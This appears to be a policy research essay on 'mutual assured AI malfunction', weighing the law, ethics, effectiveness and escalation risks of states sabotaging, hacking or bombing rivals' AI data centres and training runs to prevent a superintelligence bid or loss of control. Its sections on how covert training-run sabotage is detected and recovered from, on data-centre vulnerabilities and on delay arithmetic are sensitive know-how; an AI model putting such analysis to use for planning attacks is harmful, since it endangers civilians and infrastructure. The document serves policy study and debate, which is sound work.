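Even when a state's decision to use force is lawful, it may attack a data centre only if the centre is a military objective. This limit comes from the law of armed conflict, which applies as soon as two states exchange fire, whatever either calls the fighting. A military objective must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage.

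Lawyers had to apply this to data centres in March 2026, after Iranian drones struck Amazon sites in the Gulf. Iran said that the sites supported its enemies' military and intelligence activities. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) found no public evidence for this and called the strikes likely war crimes. It also argues that some military use would not have been enough to justify them. A bomb cannot hit only the military data in a building where several customers share the machines, though a hacker may be able to disable one group of servers.

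This last argument is contestable, because many military lawyers would treat the whole of a data centre that the armed forces use as a military objective. They would consider its civilian customers when judging whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and that test could still rule out an attack. Moffet and Travers point out that hospitals, water supplies and transport may all depend on a commercial data centre. They cite a 2021 fire at a single French site that knocked out more than 3.6 million web pages.

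An attack on a remote site that only trained a military model would be much easier to justify legally. The site's "purpose", meaning its intended future use, could count as well as its present use, so a state might not have to wait for the armed forces to start using the model. A company's general ambition to build superintelligence would be weaker evidence of a military purpose than a defence contract. Many large sites both train models and serve customers. Moffet and Travers want governments to physically separate military computing from civilian computing. This would protect civilians but also make it easier for an attacker to identify military sites.

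The law treats the people inside separately. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the possibility that some data centre staff could do so. An engineer repairing a system that selects targets during a battle might qualify. It is very hard to see how a researcher improving a model in peacetime could. The law therefore offers almost no support for the assassinations on Delaney's list.

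### The ethics of preventive war

Someone could accept all this and conclude that the law is out of date. Julian Ku, a law professor at Hofstra University, argues along these lines about Iran in *After Iran, international law no longer fits reality*. He complains that lawyers defend a framework that cannot capture real moral differences between wars. Philosophers were debating the morality of preventive war long before 2026.

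Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) allows a state to strike first in some cases where the *Caroline* standard would not. Walzer sets three conditions: a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. He thought Israel met this standard in 1967. A rival's AI project might meet the third condition and, if it had military aims, the second. The first is harder to meet, because wanting to be the most powerful country is different from intending to attack another.

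Walzer also examines an argument made by eighteenth-century statesmen that closely resembles MAIM. They held that the balance of power protected everyone's freedom and that fighting early, before the balance tipped, would bring smaller losses than fighting later. Walzer, drawing on Edmund Burke, answers that power is always shifting, so a state that accepted this reasoning would fight one useless war after another. He concludes that it is better to wait until the stronger state misuses its power.

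Hendrycks and Khoja could reasonably reply that waiting for misuse makes sense only if the weaker state can still resist when misuse comes, and a superintelligent rival might make resistance impossible. If the shift in power were permanent, a single failure to act could be worse than several needless wars. But leaders have often believed they had one last chance to act before power shifted. In 1914 German generals feared that within a few years Russia would be too strong to fight, and this helped persuade them to risk war. An exception for permanent shifts would be sound if governments could recognise them, but the experience of 1914 suggests that frightened governments see them too readily.

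David Luban's *Preventive War* (2004) argues that a general rule permitting preventive war would create some of the danger it was meant to address, because two rivals would each have grounds to fear an attack and therefore grounds to launch one. Luban makes an exception for what he calls rogue states, which combine militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it and a growing ability to do harm. He thinks a highly probable attack by such a state can be treated like an imminent one.

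The exception does not help much between the United States and China, because each could apply Luban's description to the other. It also does not depend on AI. If a government really fitted the description, its conduct would provide most of the justification, and a large training run would matter only because it increased the government's ability to do harm.

Most of this debate concerns war, but actions on the lower rungs may need a less demanding standard. In the preface to a 2006 edition of his book, Walzer wrote that force short of war, such as an embargo or a no-fly zone, should be easier to justify than war itself, but not so easy that it leads to war. Under such a standard, evidence that would not justify a missile strike could justify sabotage that wastes a month of a company's computing time and injures no one. The attacker would still have to consider the risk that the victim would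 escalate.

### Is a bid for dominance an act of war?

Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), criticised MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, describing the threat to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the one behaving coercively, while the state threatening sabotage is trying to preserve a balance of power. They add that seeking dominance through superintelligence can itself be considered an act of war.

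If a government openly announced that it would use superintelligence to disarm every other country, it would be strange to call those countries the aggressors for interfering with its computers. The announcement might also be an unlawful threat of force. But Article 51 of the UN Charter requires an armed attack, not just an "act of war", and the International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case that the only legal limits on a state's armaments are those it has accepted. By that reasoning, building up AI that could design missiles is no more an armed attack than building up the missiles themselves.

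Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change, as they did over mutual assured destruction. But in that case governments came to accept retaliation after a nuclear attack, which Article 51 of the UN Charter already covers, and never a general right to strike first at a nuclear programme. Governments can agree that a technology is dangerous without accepting that any frightened state has the right to destroy it. By 1981 most countries had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet the Security Council still condemned Israel that year for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor.

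*Aggression, Plain and Simple* acknowledges that law can change through violation. This happens when a state breaks an existing rule in the name of a new one, and other states accept the new rule for everyone. MAIM does better by this standard than the attack on Iran, because its proponents have set out a principle that applies to all the great powers. But the principle would apply to the United States first, because American companies are ahead. Washington would have to accept that China was entitled to sabotage OpenAI or Anthropic on the same terms, and it is difficult to imagine an American president saying so.

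The vague trigger weakens the argument further. If a bid for dominance is an act of war, governments need to know what counts as such a bid, but MAIM leaves each government to decide for itself. Mazarr, quoting the RAND critique, warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side examines the other's AI development with near paranoia.

A government that attacks first must explain to other countries what its rival did wrong, and saying that the rival made it nervous is not enough. Ambiguity about what would trigger an attack does not help with this, though it may help to deter the rival, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue. Their clearest trigger, a fully autonomous recursion, is at least a specific activity. But a company might be running the recursion to make money or cure diseases, and the attacker would have to infer an aim of domination from the activity alone. The justification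 is strongest where a government has declared a hostile aim, or where states have agreed beforehand that the activity is forbidden.

### Whether losing control justifies more

A rival could lose control of its AI without having any hostile aim, so the moral argument for attacking to prevent this differs from the argument for attacking to prevent the rival's success. Preventing the rival's success protects the attacker's position, which other countries may not care about, while stopping an uncontrolled AI could protect everyone, including the rival's own citizens, who never agreed to the risk. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even a state's allies would have reason for grave concern if it undertook a recursion.

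Legally, though, self-defence fits the accidental danger less well, because a state that loses control of its own technology has not attacked anybody. A different doctrine, confusingly also called necessity, comes closer. It can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if that was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The standard example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-flagged tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil after other measures had failed, and nobody protested.

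The International Court of Justice has said that a peril can be imminent even if it is far off, provided that it is certain and inevitable. For a state citing a danger from AI, this test is easier to meet than the *Caroline* standard on timing but far harder on proof. Even Hendrycks and colleagues call loss of control highly likely rather than certain, and many AI developers would dispute that it is highly likely.

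Two other conditions limit the plea. It cannot excuse a breach of the most basic rules of international law, including the prohibition of aggression, so it might cover covert interference with a training run but not a missile strike on another country's soil. A state also cannot rely on the plea if it helped to create the peril, so a government that sabotaged its rival's recursion while racing towards its own would find it hard to claim that it was protecting humanity.

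The reason for the attack can also affect the choice of target. A military project's contribution to a future war may help make its data centre a military objective. A reckless civilian laboratory may do dangerous work but contribute nothing to military action, in which case the law of armed conflict protects its buildings. Fear of an accident may therefore be a weaker legal argument for an airstrike than fear of military use, although it is the stronger moral argument for stopping the project.

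The Security Council may authorise force against a threat to peace without waiting for an armed attack. In 2014 it even called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa such a threat. But if the country running the project has a veto, it can block authorisation. The General Assembly might recommend action instead. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* favours this route when the Council is deadlocked, though whether the Assembly's support can make force lawful is disputed.

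The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a draft treaty meant to supply the missing authority. Article XII invokes Article 51 and says that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" against superintelligence anywhere on earth. It would allow cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort, require the attacker to state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and have an executive council review each attack afterwards. Countries that signed would agree not to treat such attacks as aggression.

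These safeguards answer several objections to MAIM, and consent would make an attack on a signatory much easier to justify legally, although lawyers might argue about whether a state can consent years in advance. The draft claims the same right against countries that never signed, and so never consented. A treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined it, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' Charter obligations prevail over their other agreements. The signatories could promise not to punish one another for bombing an outsider's data centre, but that promise would not make the bombing legal.

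## Estimating how much each rung would delay a rival

A state that attacks a rival's AI project mainly gains time. How much time it gains matters a great deal, because the leading states may be only months apart. If Mahmood is right that China is about seven months behind, a six-month delay to American AI would almost close the gap, while a six-week delay would hardly change it.

The attacker cares about when the rival's project reaches the capability the attacker fears, and an attack's effect on that date can differ from the damage it does. An attack could wreck a building for a year but delay the project by only a week because the work moved elsewhere. A company could also lose months after an attack that broke nothing, because its engineers no longer trusted their model.

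Nobody has observed a state trying to stop a rival's frontier AI project, so every estimate relies on judgement or analogy. Delaney comes closest to an overall figure. He puts the chance that Chinese pressure will hold back American AI at one in four, which he gets by multiplying three probabilities: a 70 per cent chance that China comes to expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it then attacks and causes a delay of at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States then backs down. The second figure covers China's willingness as well as its ability, so he must think a determined China would have at least a 60 per cent chance of causing such a delay, though his list of possible attacks extends to nuclear weapons.

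### Why AI looks easy to disrupt

The case for large delays starts with the concentration of computing power in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja say these are too big and hot to put underground easily. The chip supply is also fragile, and they call security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax". A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from its research.

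The sites have grown since they wrote. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts in November. Colossus 2 follows with 946 and OpenAI's site at Abilene with 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should pass 2,200 megawatts in 2028. (These are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about four in five should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.)

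AI computing capacity is spread across many sites, though some are large. Epoch AI estimates that in early June 2026 the largest site had about a tenth of the total capacity of the 40 or so working sites it listed, and the five largest together had about two-fifths. Their true shares of the world's AI computing power are lower, because the data leave out many smaller data centres. An attacker might need to disable only one site to interrupt a company's biggest training run, but would have to disable a great many to stop a whole country's AI development. Mazarr has the second task in mind when he says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

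The United States would lose more computing capacity than China if one of its large data centres were disabled, but it would also have far more left. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026).

Known intrusions partly support the complaint about security. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of its technology from staff discussions, but had not reached the systems on which the company builds its models. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems for China's benefit. Neither thief is known to have delayed the victim's work. Delaying a project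 for months is harder than stealing a file, which requires access only once, because the attacker must reach the right systems at the right time, and probably more than once.

### Spying, sabotage and hacking

Espionage causes no delay by itself. It can slow a rival if a company finds a spy and adds security checks that make its researchers less productive, but few governments would spy for that reason.

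Covert sabotage of a training run would probably cause a delay of weeks. Abecassis points out in his essay for MIRI that developers track a model's performance closely during pretraining, so they would plausibly notice interference long before the run finished. They also save copies of the model as they go and can return to the last good one, so they would lose only the work done since that copy and the time spent finding the fault. If sabotage went unnoticed for three weeks and engineers needed another week to trace it, the project would lose four weeks. To delay the project by a year, the saboteur would need 13 such successes against people who had learned what to look for.

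Suspicion of sabotage could delay a rival for longer than the damage itself. If China hid malicious code in an American model, as Delaney imagines, the code would be hard to find, and a cautious government might insist on training a new model. But a company in a hurry could keep using the suspect model for research while the armed forces waited, so this kind of sabotage may delay weapons more than it delays an intelligence recursion.

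In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, sabotage also slowed AI development without stopping it. He had not yet seen a scenario in which even physical strikes could halt it. But his sample was small, and the people who design and referee an exercise have to decide how well each attack works. The results are therefore useful as a record of what informed people find plausible, but they are not an independent test of it.

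Overt cyberattacks could do more, especially if they destroyed equipment. The best-documented attack on that scale is Stuxnet, although its makers meant it to stay secret. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant in late 2009 and early 2010, probably because of Stuxnet. Abecassis's figure of 11 per cent refers to these replaced centrifuges.

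How long this delayed Iran is disputed. In 2012 David Sanger of The New York Times reported internal Obama administration estimates that the wider cyber campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. He also found experts inside and outside the government who doubted this, because Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered. Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, went further, arguing in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown during the period of the attacks. Both sides could be partly right, since the attacks could have slowed the programme's growth without stopping it. But nobody can observe how fast Iran would have progressed without the worm, and officials who had approved the operation had a motive to believe it worked.

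AI hardware may be harder to damage in this way. Natanz held thousands of similar centrifuges in one plant, whereas Abecassis expects that an attack on AI chips would meet different kinds of hardware under different owners, who could limit the harm simply by turning off the power. The attack would probably reach only part of its target before someone did so. Iran also had to build its replacement centrifuges under sanctions, while an American company could order more chips if its suppliers had them available.

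### What happened to data centres in the Gulf

The strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 are the best evidence so far of what physical attacks do to such buildings. Iranian drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and damaged another in Bahrain by landing nearby (Fortune, 2026). Amazon described structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

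Recovery took longer than Amazon first suggested. At the end of April, it expected recovery to take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). On 15 September, six and a half months after the strikes, it said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain or one in the Emirates (AFP in Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). It was still trying to restore two others in the Emirates. Some data that customers had kept only at the lost sites was permanently lost.

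Most customers were nevertheless working again, having restored their backups at Amazon data centres in other regions or copied over whatever they could still reach. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no completion date, promising only an update in the coming months. It also reports that Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. Iran's strikes put several buildings out of use for more than half a year but did not greatly slow Amazon.

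A frontier AI project might take longer to recover, because a large training run needs far more machines than a bank's website does. Its chips must also be able to exchange data quickly, and few places have enough of them to spare. Justin Copie, the head of an Amazon partner company, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity has become. On the other hand, backups mattered so much at these commercial sites because some of their many customers had not made any. An AI company that expected an attack would keep copies of its best model in several places.

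### How fast a country could replace its losses

A rival can replace a destroyed data centre quickly if it has the money, power and chips. According to Epoch AI, the Colossus 2 data centre went from no working AI chips at the end of February 2025 to the equivalent of 280,000 Nvidia H100 chips by mid-October. The record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so if someone destroyed the world's largest site, another would soon have overtaken it anyway.

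A simple calculation shows what this growth does to an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a country's computing power doubles every nine months, that an attack destroys a share *f* of it, and that new chips keep arriving on the original schedule. If the country had 1 unit before the attack, then *t* months later it has:

2^(t/9) − f

The rival is back to 1 unit when t = 9 × log₂(1 + f). It remains behind its original plan after that, but by less and less, because each new batch of chips is much larger than the one it lost.

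| Share destroyed | Time to regain the old level | How far behind plan two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.4 months | Less than 1 month |
| 50% | 5.3 months | About 1 month |
| 90% | 8.3 months | About 2 months |

On these assumptions, the effect of destroying even nine-tenths of the country's computing power would have nearly worn off after two years. The government could shorten the delay to its most important project by giving it a larger share of the surviving chips. If that project had been using a quarter of the country's chips and an attack destroyed half the country's total, it could continue at full size with half of those left.

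This estimate depends mostly on the assumption about new chips. If the attacker also cut off the supply for a year, the rival would be about a year further behind, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise fragile supply chains. But a blockade doesn't affect chips already installed, so it works best years before the danger arrives, when a government has the least evidence that it needs one. It might also deprive the attacker's own projects of chips, because both countries depend on some of the same factories.

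The table measures computing power, but a project's progress also depends on its researchers' ideas, code and saved models. The researchers would keep these after an attack, so the project might be set back less than its hardware. During a recursion, the setback could be much larger. If progress were ten times faster than before, a six-month stoppage would lose the project five years of progress at the earlier pace. An attack that could be decisive during a recursion might therefore achieve almost nothing two years before it began.

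### Hardening and dispersal

A country that expected an attack would move its computing power. Wildeford and Delaney mention several ways to make strikes less effective, including moving a training run after an attack, spreading it across many sites, and building data centres underground or in other hard-to-reach places. They also expect advances in algorithms to depend less and less on any particular building.

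If an ordinary data centre takes two years to build, Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate implies six to ten years for an underground one. A country that stopped building on the surface until its underground data centres were ready could therefore lose more time than it would to most of the attacks it feared. It would do better to keep building on the surface while it worked on a protected site, although it would be exposed until that site was ready.

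Spreading a training run across several sites is quicker than building underground, but it also slows the training, because chips in different cities exchange data more slowly than chips in the same building. The size of this delay depends on the training method, and engineers are working to reduce it for commercial reasons, such as the difficulty of getting enough electricity in one place. Delaney thinks computing is currently centralised and relatively easy to sabotage, but he lists hardened sites and distributed training among the reasons an attack might fail. The case for MAIM was probably stronger in 2025 than it will be in 2030, unless states agree to stay vulnerable.

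### What bombing did to nuclear programmes

Governments have much more experience of attacking nuclear programmes, and even there they cannot agree on how much time they gained.

Osirak is the oldest and most disputed of these cases. Iraq still had no bomb ten years after Israel destroyed the reactor, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended its programme. Supporters of the attack give it some of the credit for Iraq's failure to build a bomb. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the war, thanked the Israeli air force commander for making the job easier.

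The inspectors also found that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium for a bomb, on a scale that surprised them. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, used Iraqi sources to reconstruct the programme in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She found that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also prompted it to start a covert weapons programme. By 1991 Iraq was nearly able to build a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, told CNN in 2003 that the effort grew from 400 people and $400 million before the attack to 7,000 people and $10 billion after it. Hamza was badly wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2002, so his figures may be unreliable, but Braut-Hegghammer also describes an effort that grew after the attack.

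Whether Israel gained time depends on what Iraq would otherwise have done. The attack may have delayed Saddam Hussein by years if he was already determined to build a bomb with the reactor, but if he was undecided, as Braut-Hegghammer's evidence suggests, it may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer. A state that bombed an AI project would face the same uncertainty, since a company's commercial work could become a secret national programme within months of the attack.

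Within days of the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, officials disagreed about how long they would delay the country's nuclear programme. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June, nine days after Israel began its own attacks, and President Trump said they had been "obliterated". A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, put the delay at a few months. The director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild several destroyed facilities, and by early July the Pentagon's spokesman estimated a delay of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

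These estimates partly measure different things. Rebuilding an industrial plant takes longer than setting up a few centrifuges, and a country that wants one bomb may need only the centrifuges. The delay also depended heavily on whether Iran could recover about 440 kilograms of uranium that it had already enriched to 60 per cent, most of the way to weapons grade. Inspectors lost track of this uranium during the fighting. If Iran could recover it, it would not have to repeat years of earlier work.

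An AI project's saved models are a close equivalent of a nuclear programme's uranium. They hold most of the value of the training that produced them, and they are far easier to hide than uranium because a company can keep copies in a dozen cities. An attacker could destroy every chip that had trained a model and still leave the model intact. The rival would need new chips to run it on a large scale, so the attack would delay the project without taking it back to the beginning.

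The United States and Israel attacked Iran again only eight months after the first bombing, which suggests that they either did not trust the delay they had gained in 2025 or wanted more than delay. The second campaign is a poor measure of delay because it was part of a wider war, and damage to the nuclear programme is hard to separate from damage to the state that ran it.

### Whether the prospect of delay deters

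An attack that would delay a rival by only a few months might still be worth threatening if the threat persuaded the rival not to start its project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, the RAND researchers who criticised MAIM, doubt that it would. They argue that a state loses its project whether it halts the work itself or carries on and is sabotaged. If the two losses are essentially the same, the state may as well carry on and hope to escape sabotage.

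The comparison can be put in symbols. Let *p* be the chance that the project succeeds in spite of attacks, *V* the value of success, and *K* whatever the state loses by carrying on rather than halting. It carries on if:

p × V > K

If V is 1,000 and K is 50, a 5 per cent chance of success is enough. The objection amounts to saying that K is small. Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that V is enormous. He doubts that delay alone would deter a highly motivated state if the prize is permanent security and the alternative is domination by a rival.

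"Essentially the same" is a slight overstatement. A state that halts early saves the money it would have spent and keeps data centres that can do other profitable work. Carrying on could lose it both, along with whatever else the attack damaged. Companies such as Amazon are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so K is not trivial. If K were 200 instead of 50, the state would need a 20 per cent chance of success. Abecassis also allows that cautious leaders might reject a gamble that looked good on average if they thought they would very probably lose a huge investment.

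Mazarr adds that a rival could prevent an attack by reaching superintelligence first. In that case, a rival threatened with sabotage would have reason to work quickly and secretly, and might take more risks with safety to finish sooner.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND objection and reply that MAIM can be useful even if it never stops a determined state, because it would still raise the state's costs and steer it away from the riskiest methods.

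The point about methods is the stronger part of this reply, because it means the threat only has to make a recursion worse than some safer way of developing AI, rather than make racing worse than halting. Suppose that a successful recursion is worth 1,000, and that the threat of sabotage cuts its chance of success from 60 to 20 per cent. Its expected value falls from 600 to 200. A slower project, with people directing the research, might be worth only 400 but have a 70 per cent chance of success if nobody attacks it, for an expected value of 280. The threat would then lead the state to choose the slower project over the recursion, though not to halt.

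This works only if the other side leaves the slower project alone. A state that expected sabotage either way would have no reason to choose the safer method, and the difficulties with triggers and false alarms described earlier make that expectation reasonable. The slower project must also be less dangerous to the other side. If it still led to dominance, the threat would only have postponed the problem.

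Delay may be enough for Hendrycks and Khoja, who hope that MAIM will hold off destabilising projects for some years while states build something more stable. But threats sometimes fail, and the attacker then has to impose the delay by force. If each successful attack delayed the rival by six months, a three-year delay would take six attacks, and the rival would repair, disperse and guard its computers more carefully after each one.

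## Predicting how the rival would respond

Each of the six attacks would also give the rival a chance to retaliate. Even a state that gained three years by sabotage would regret the campaign if it ended in nuclear war, so a ladder is useful only if both sides can escalate slowly and stop. Since the 1960s, strategists have doubted that they can. Research on cyberattacks is more encouraging, though most of it concerns attacks with far lower stakes.

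### Doubts about ladders

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy at the same time as Kahn, thought the danger of losing control made some threats believable. A sane leader would not deliberately start a nuclear war over a limited quarrel, but might take a step that could lead to one by accident. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". He pictured the brink of war as a slope that grows steeper towards the drop, so nobody can be sure which step will cause a fall.

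On this view, a state cannot get the benefit of a ladder without accepting some danger. Suppose each attack on an AI project has a 5 per cent chance of starting a war that neither government wants. A campaign of six attacks then has a 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent, chance of starting one. If the risk is 1 per cent per attack, the chance for the campaign is about 6 per cent.

The political scientist Richard Smoke gave reasons to expect the risk to rise with each step, whereas that calculation keeps it constant. In *War: Controlling Escalation* (1977), he studied five conflicts, from the Seven Years' War to the Spanish Civil War, in which governments crossed limits that both sides had recognised. Each crossing left fewer obvious places to stop and changed what leaders expected of one another. Governments also tended to misjudge how their own moves looked to the other side.

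Johnson points out that two states can be on different rungs at the same time. A government that disrupts a rival's data centre may think it has reached the third group of the MAIM ladder, the overt cyberattack. If the data centre also serves the armed forces, the victim may think a war has begun. Johnson also describes a "capability/vulnerability paradox", in which both sides have a reason to strike first when a military depends on a resource that is easy to attack. The more an army relies on AI, the more tempting its data centres are as targets and the more alarming any intrusion into them is.

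Fear makes such misunderstandings worse. Johnson draws on the work of Robert Jervis, who analysed the security dilemma, a situation in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. To be ready to sabotage an AI project, a state has to get into its rival's networks well in advance. It may regard this as insurance, but a rival that discovers the intrusion cannot know whether an attack will follow. The rival could protect the project by moving it underground, but the first state could easily see that as preparation for a bid for dominance.

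A third country could exploit the confusion. Johnson gives the example of a "false flag" cyberattack on a country's nuclear command systems, disguised as someone else's work. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. If Russia did so and made the attack look Chinese, the United States might wrongly retaliate against China.

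RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Forrest Morgan and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of escalation because each needs a different remedy. A state can discourage deliberate escalation through deterrence. Inadvertent escalation happens when a government crosses a line it did not know was important, so preventing it requires the two sides to explain their lines to each other. Accidental escalation, such as a pilot bombing the wrong building, calls for better control of one's own forces. Publishing a ladder for AI might help with inadvertent escalation, but it would not prevent sabotage software from spreading to a hospital, or stop a rival that understood the ladder from deliberately going straight to the top.

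Rebecca Hersman, an American nuclear policy specialist, doubts that the ladder is still a useful picture of escalation. In *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020), she argues that cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons that threaten nuclear forces can suddenly turn low-level hostility into a nuclear crisis, skipping the rungs between. AI sabotage could do this if the victim had begun to use the damaged model for missile warning, since the first sign of the attack might then be a false report of incoming missiles.

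### How often cyberattacks have escalated

Two decades of state hacking have not produced the wars we would expect if conflicts escalated this easily. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found in a 2014 study that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states engaged in cyber conflict between 2001 and 2011, and that the attacks were mostly minor. Later research has generally found the same pattern. Governments usually answer hacking with more hacking, sanctions, criminal charges or nothing.

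The possible exceptions are weak. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and airstrikes that weekend.

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether people react to the method of an attack or to the damage it does. For a 2019 article in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*, they gave Americans accounts of attacks on the United States that had comparable effects but used cyber, conventional or nuclear means. Respondents were much less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack. This supports Stokes's view that hacking might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and it gives some reason to put cyberattacks below missile strikes on a ladder. However, the respondents were members of the public, who had no intelligence briefings and faced none of the pressure from allies and generals that leaders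 would.

War games bring in people with more relevant experience. Schneider reviewed six large games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016. In five of them, the players launched cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had begun, partly because they feared hacking would escalate the crisis. They were also reluctant to answer the other side's cyberattacks with force.

A larger 2023 study by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer used 580 players. Teams ran a country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some learned that their own nuclear command system might have a cyber vulnerability, some received a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's system, and others had both or neither. Fear of being hacked did not push teams into using nuclear weapons early. Confidence in their own cyber weapon was more worrying, because it encouraged teams to attack the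 enemy's nuclear forces. Some teams that learned of the possible vulnerability wanted to automate the launch decision or delegate it to lower commanders, which would make an accidental launch more likely.

### Does this carry over to AI?

These findings may not apply to the MAIM ladder, because states choose which cyberattacks to make and presumably avoid those they expect to start a war. The historical record therefore shows that the attacks governments considered safe were mostly safe. It includes almost no attacks meant to deny a great power something it considered vital.

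The closest precedent is Iran, whose leaders cared a great deal about their nuclear programme and answered the campaign against it largely in kind. American officials blamed Iran for a virus that wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012. In 2016 American prosecutors charged seven Iranians over attacks that had disrupted the websites of 46 financial institutions. After assassins killed several Iranian scientists, some with magnetic bombs, a similar bomb hit an Israeli embassy car in New Delhi in February 2012, and Israel blamed Iran. None of this led directly to war. However, Iran was far weaker than the United States, and it had more to lose from a war than China or the United States would from a limited exchange.

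Iran's behaviour suggests that a sabotaged state may retaliate against an easily reached target instead of the attacker's equivalent programme. If the United States damaged a Chinese training run, Beijing might find an American port or bank easier to hit than OpenAI. Even if both sides used only cyberattacks, the conflict would have spread beyond AI, which is the highest group on the MAIM ladder.

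The 580-player study points to another danger, that a government that had secretly gained access to all its rival's large data centres might feel in control and take risks elsewhere, for example over Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that a state that does not know an enemy has already compromised its systems may enter a confrontation it would otherwise have avoided, so both sides could go to war expecting to win.

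On this evidence, one limited cyberattack on an AI project would probably draw a limited response, but a campaign might draw a stronger one. If the first sabotage succeeded but didn't stop the rival, the attacker would have to repeat it or escalate. By then the rival would have months of evidence that someone was trying to keep it weak.

### Would an attacker dare?

The victim's likely response also affects whether anyone believes the threat. Wildeford and Delaney argue that attackers under MAIM can themselves be deterred. A Chinese government thinking about hacking an American AI project would have to consider the 2018 American policy that left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. It might reasonably prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If American leaders expected this, they would carry on with the project.

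The RAND critics, Mazarr and his colleagues, reach a similar conclusion by considering what a decisive attack would require. They see no way to hit enough AI-related targets without nuclear weapons. A state that wanted to threaten to stop a superpower's whole AI effort would therefore have to threaten nuclear attack, and few people would believe such a threat over a research programme. A threat to interrupt one training run is more believable, but carrying it out would achieve less.

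In the collection that includes Kreps's paper on AGI, Stanford political scientist James Fearon gives another reason for doubt. He argues that even a state with an enormous AI lead could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, because the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. According to the collection's editors, he also thinks no one could test such an attack in realistic conditions. If he is right, a country that is falling behind in AI can still protect itself with nuclear weapons, so it has less need to attack the leading country. The leading country would also keep its nuclear weapons, which makes attacking it more dangerous. Both considerations favour restraint, at least among leaders who accept his argument.

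Secrecy makes threats on the lower rungs more credible. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, notes that the threat of punishment deters less when an attacker can hide its part in cyberattacks, sabotage or assassination. A state that expects to escape blame has less reason to fear retaliation, so its rival has more reason to expect sabotage. A state could not hide its part in a missile strike in the same way. The most credible threats are therefore the ones that the previous estimates suggest would delay a rival by only weeks or months.

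Rendall and colleagues likewise find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war over activity that looks harmless, and they add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act. But they think a government might accept a risk of nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if an intelligence explosion was plainly under way. President Kennedy had photographs of the missiles in Cuba, and a leader who wanted to act against an intelligence explosion would need evidence nearly as persuasive.

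### Can early rungs show resolve?

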